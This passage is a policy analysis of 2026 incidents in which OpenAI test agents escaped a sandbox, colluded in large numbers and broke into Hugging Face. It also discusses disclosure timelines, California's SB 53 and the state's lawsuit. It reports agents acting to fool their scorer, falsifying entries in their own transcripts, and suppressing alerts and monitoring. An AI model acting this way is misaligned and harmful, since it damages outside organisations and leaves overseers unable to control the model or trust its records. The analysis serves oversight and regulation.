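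Other members of Congress want to go further than either company proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

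Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump can veto whatever the Democratic majorities pass. At the panel on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, did not expect the president to sign one in that time.

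## How disclosure worked in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked another company. California's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents had been in force for half a year, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the attack. The victim disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI did. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside investigators publish their own.

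### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment that was meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two models took part. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a version with more safeguards. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

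Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
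| 27 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test have gained control of a shared internal server | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff trace the activity to the test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The server has failed under the agents' activity | OpenAI discovers the agents' administrator access, takes the server offline and tells the software's maker the next day |
| 8–13 July | After OpenAI resumes its cyber tests, agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face catches the intrusion; OpenAI does not notice it |
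| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data | Neither company yet knows of the connection |
| 20 July | After a new alert the day before, OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved | The public |

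OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection and told the public the next day, faster than any of the state laws would have required. The delay came before that, as an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet about 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and the June alert came 14 days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

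It is therefore hard to give a single date on which OpenAI "knew". One team saw part of the problem in May, and on-call staff saw more of it in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the agents were passing messages to one another through the server, or why this mattered.

A duty to report escapes that have not yet harmed anyone could have made a difference. If the 27 June alert had started a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell an official by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline like California's, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. An official might have done nothing with an early report, but someone outside the company could have asked why the test was still running.

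Early reports are also likely to contain mistakes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) says that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and on 30 July corrected its account of other organisations' roles. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report on 24 July but gave no date. OpenAI presented a timeline at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the full report on 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the timeline, based on a video of the presentation. A report filed within 72 hours would have missed much of this, which is a good reason to let companies correct their reports, as California does, but a weak reason to let them delay reporting.

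### Two slower disclosures

OpenAI took longer to disclose another incident. In June its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint against the company, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The incident, which involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, did not become public until September.

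Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
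| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June | September | 3 months |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 30 July | Up to 4 months |

The gaps between incident and disclosure do not show which company was more forthcoming, because outsiders also need to know when each company discovered the incident. A company that announces a break-in three months after it happened may have discovered it only the day before, which is a monitoring problem, or may have known at once and kept it secret. The list of items in a California incident report includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so even an official who has the report might have to ask the company when it found out.

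Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it publicly, which gave OpenAI a known attack to compare with its own logs. Other victims may not notice an intrusion, and the developer may then be the only one who can tell them about it.

Sometimes neither the developer nor the victim told the public. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The European Commission learned of some incidents before the public did.

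### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

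Before the report, people had assumed that the attack involved one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents had joined it. They were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

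Wijk and colleagues also explained the motive more precisely than OpenAI, which describes agents looking for models, datasets and solutions that might help with their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were confident that nobody could solve them. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the reason to cheat. Agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

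The finding with the most legal weight concerned the transcripts of the agents' own actions. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with them. Roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained entries in which an agent had disguised one command as another, though always on a small scale. Whenever the agents wrote about their reasons, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than a person, but the entries would also have misled an engineer who read them.

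The investigators could not have done this work from public documents. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with them, made staff available for questions and let them run far more automated analysis than an ordinary customer could. The investigators used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models but took no payment, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

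OpenAI also limited what the investigators examined. They covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, focusing on the last week, so they did not examine the warning signs in May. They also did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or the agents' later takeover of some of its systems. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

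Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) relays criticism of the short visit and narrow scope. The criticism is fair about the company's conduct, because the investigators could explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, which is what a regulator or a court would most want to know. Encode's Nathan Calvin said that what OpenAI knew and when remained an "open question".

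### Did SB 53 cover the attack?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. The state's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and an event needs to satisfy only one of them.

The part on **access to model weights** applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. No injury from the attack is known, so this part doesn't apply, whatever the agents did inside OpenAI's systems.

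**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The harm to Hugging Face was serious but almost certainly far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Their conduct does closely match what the legislature had in mind, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

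**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no one was hurt as a result, so this requirement isn't met either. If even one person had been hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

**Deception of the developer.** This is the only part that does not require harm, and here the case is closer than Snow's statement suggests.

| What the law requires | Evidence that the attack qualifies | Evidence that it does not |
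|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques | Agents falsified entries in their own transcripts | Investigators saw this only on a small scale |
| It uses them against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | OpenAI ran the scorer and kept the transcripts | The agents wrote of fooling a scorer, not people |
| This happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym tests hacking ability, not deception | OpenAI had removed safeguards to see what the agents could do |
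| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called this the first known unauthorised attack by an automated group of agents | The main model was not for release, and OpenAI says the guardrails on its products would have detected the attack |

Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute excludes only evaluations meant to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself. A hacking test in which agents unexpectedly falsify their records would not obviously be excluded. The weakest part of the argument that the incident was reportable is probably the requirement that the deception be "against the developer". If that requires an intention to deceive OpenAI's staff, the agents' written reasoning is evidence that the incident does not qualify. If it is enough that the agents tried to corrupt a check OpenAI relied on, the incident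 could qualify.

Snow also spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published the evidence about falsified transcripts. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable for an incident such as the theft of an employee's password, but less so for an attack by the company's own models.

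A later episode fits the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, but someone would still have to decide whether the agents' behavior was deceptive and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot see whether OpenAI filed one.

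### Wiener's objection and Anthropic's definition

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut down models. Calvin thinks the state could by now have been setting up those audits and requiring further measures against loss of control.

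Wiener is defending his own bill, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed agents passing messages through an internal server. But the compromise removed the outside check that might have examined OpenAI's tests without the company's invitation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

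The law has problems beyond one definition. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of incident reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have decided not to report.

Anthropic's proposed definition of June 2026 would probably have led to the same result as California's, because no outsider stole weights in this attack and loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic's own test breaches would not have met the loss-of-control clause either, unless someone was hurt. The notice to affected organisations that OpenAI requested in August would address the actual harm more directly.

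European rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI never put it on the market. A rule based on the victim's loss would avoid this problem, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whichever model was responsible and whether or not OpenAI planned to sell it.

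### California goes to court

California could also use laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

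The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code concerns public nuisances, meaning harms to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The main claims do not depend on SB 53, but the state may still rely on it somewhere in the argument, because a breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

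In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The state argues that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The allegation that OpenAI misled people resembles the false-statement offence in Anthropic's July 2025 outline. The state can use OpenAI's published safety statements as evidence even if no incident was reportable.

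In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. The state does not have to show that the July attack injured anyone, whereas three parts of the SB 53 definition were not met because no injury was shown. The difficulty is persuading a court that a company's internal software testing can be a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on that question in this case.

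The penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, could cost far more.

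The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have caused no damage. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were similar. Even so, the public has learned more about how often control fails from this number than from any incident report under SB 53.

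OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and outside reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Bonta's office disagrees and says the company has not answered its "detailed questions" about other attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

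OpenAI's disclosures were extensive by the industry's standards, and the state is now using information from them against the company. Other companies may conclude that a shorter report would have been safer. A legal duty to disclose would reduce the temptation to withhold information, because a company could no longer avoid the risk by staying silent.

### New rules for California

In September, during the investigation, Governor Newsom signed an executive order asking a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. He also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

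Newsom presented the recommendations on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, instead of each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- They would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
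- They would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement.

The first recommendation would end SB 53's reliance on standards that developers write themselves. Outside checks and shutdown procedures were also part of SB 1047. Many of the proposals would probably need new legislation, and legislators would have to decide how much authority to give officials. In August, those officials had only a company's own account of the largest known incident.

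The shutdown power would depend on better incident reports. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, three days before the victim announced it and a week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. An official with full power to stop the model would have learned of the attack too late to prevent it. To act in time, the state would have needed to hear about the alerts in June or early July, when no outsider had yet suffered serious damage and OpenAI's staff did not think the test had to stop.

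Eight days before Newsom's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out laws such as SB 53. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, had also worked on the California Report of 2025, which set out the "trust but verify" principle that the guide defends. Singer and his colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence, since lawmakers may fix the wrong rules in place if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait too long. But they also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

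The events of 2026 show the practical importance of three choices that Singer and colleagues say will shape the system for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents by urgency.

OpenAI's revenue is so far above California's threshold that the attack does not show whether the threshold is set at the right level. A company below the threshold could train a similar model and run a similar test without having to publish a framework, so outsiders would have no account of how it meant to contain its agents. A lower threshold would cover such companies, but it would also create more paperwork for firms whose models may pose little risk.

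A specific rule in a developer's framework could have mattered more than the definition of an incident. Suppose OpenAI had promised in the framework it published under SB 53 to stop any cyber test in which agents gained control of a system outside their sandbox. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue would then have been a possible breach, for which the attorney general could seek up to $1 million whether or not anyone was hurt. A promise to respond "appropriately" would have been much harder to enforce. But if a framework is too detailed, a company might have to keep following a rule that its own engineers had found to be useless.

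Officials will need to triage reports if California widens its definition. Five developers with as many losses of control as OpenAI's 80 would produce 400 reports, most of them probably about agents that did no damage. If all of them arrived in the same form, officials could easily overlook one like the alert of 27 June. One solution would be to require developers to report within 72 hours when agents gain control of a system outside their sandbox or reach another organisation's systems, and to list lesser failures periodically. The list would still be useful, since several small escapes from one company's tests can together be a warning even if none of them would be alone.

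Some people who worked on the Carnegie guide have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of its writing group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another member of the writing group, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.
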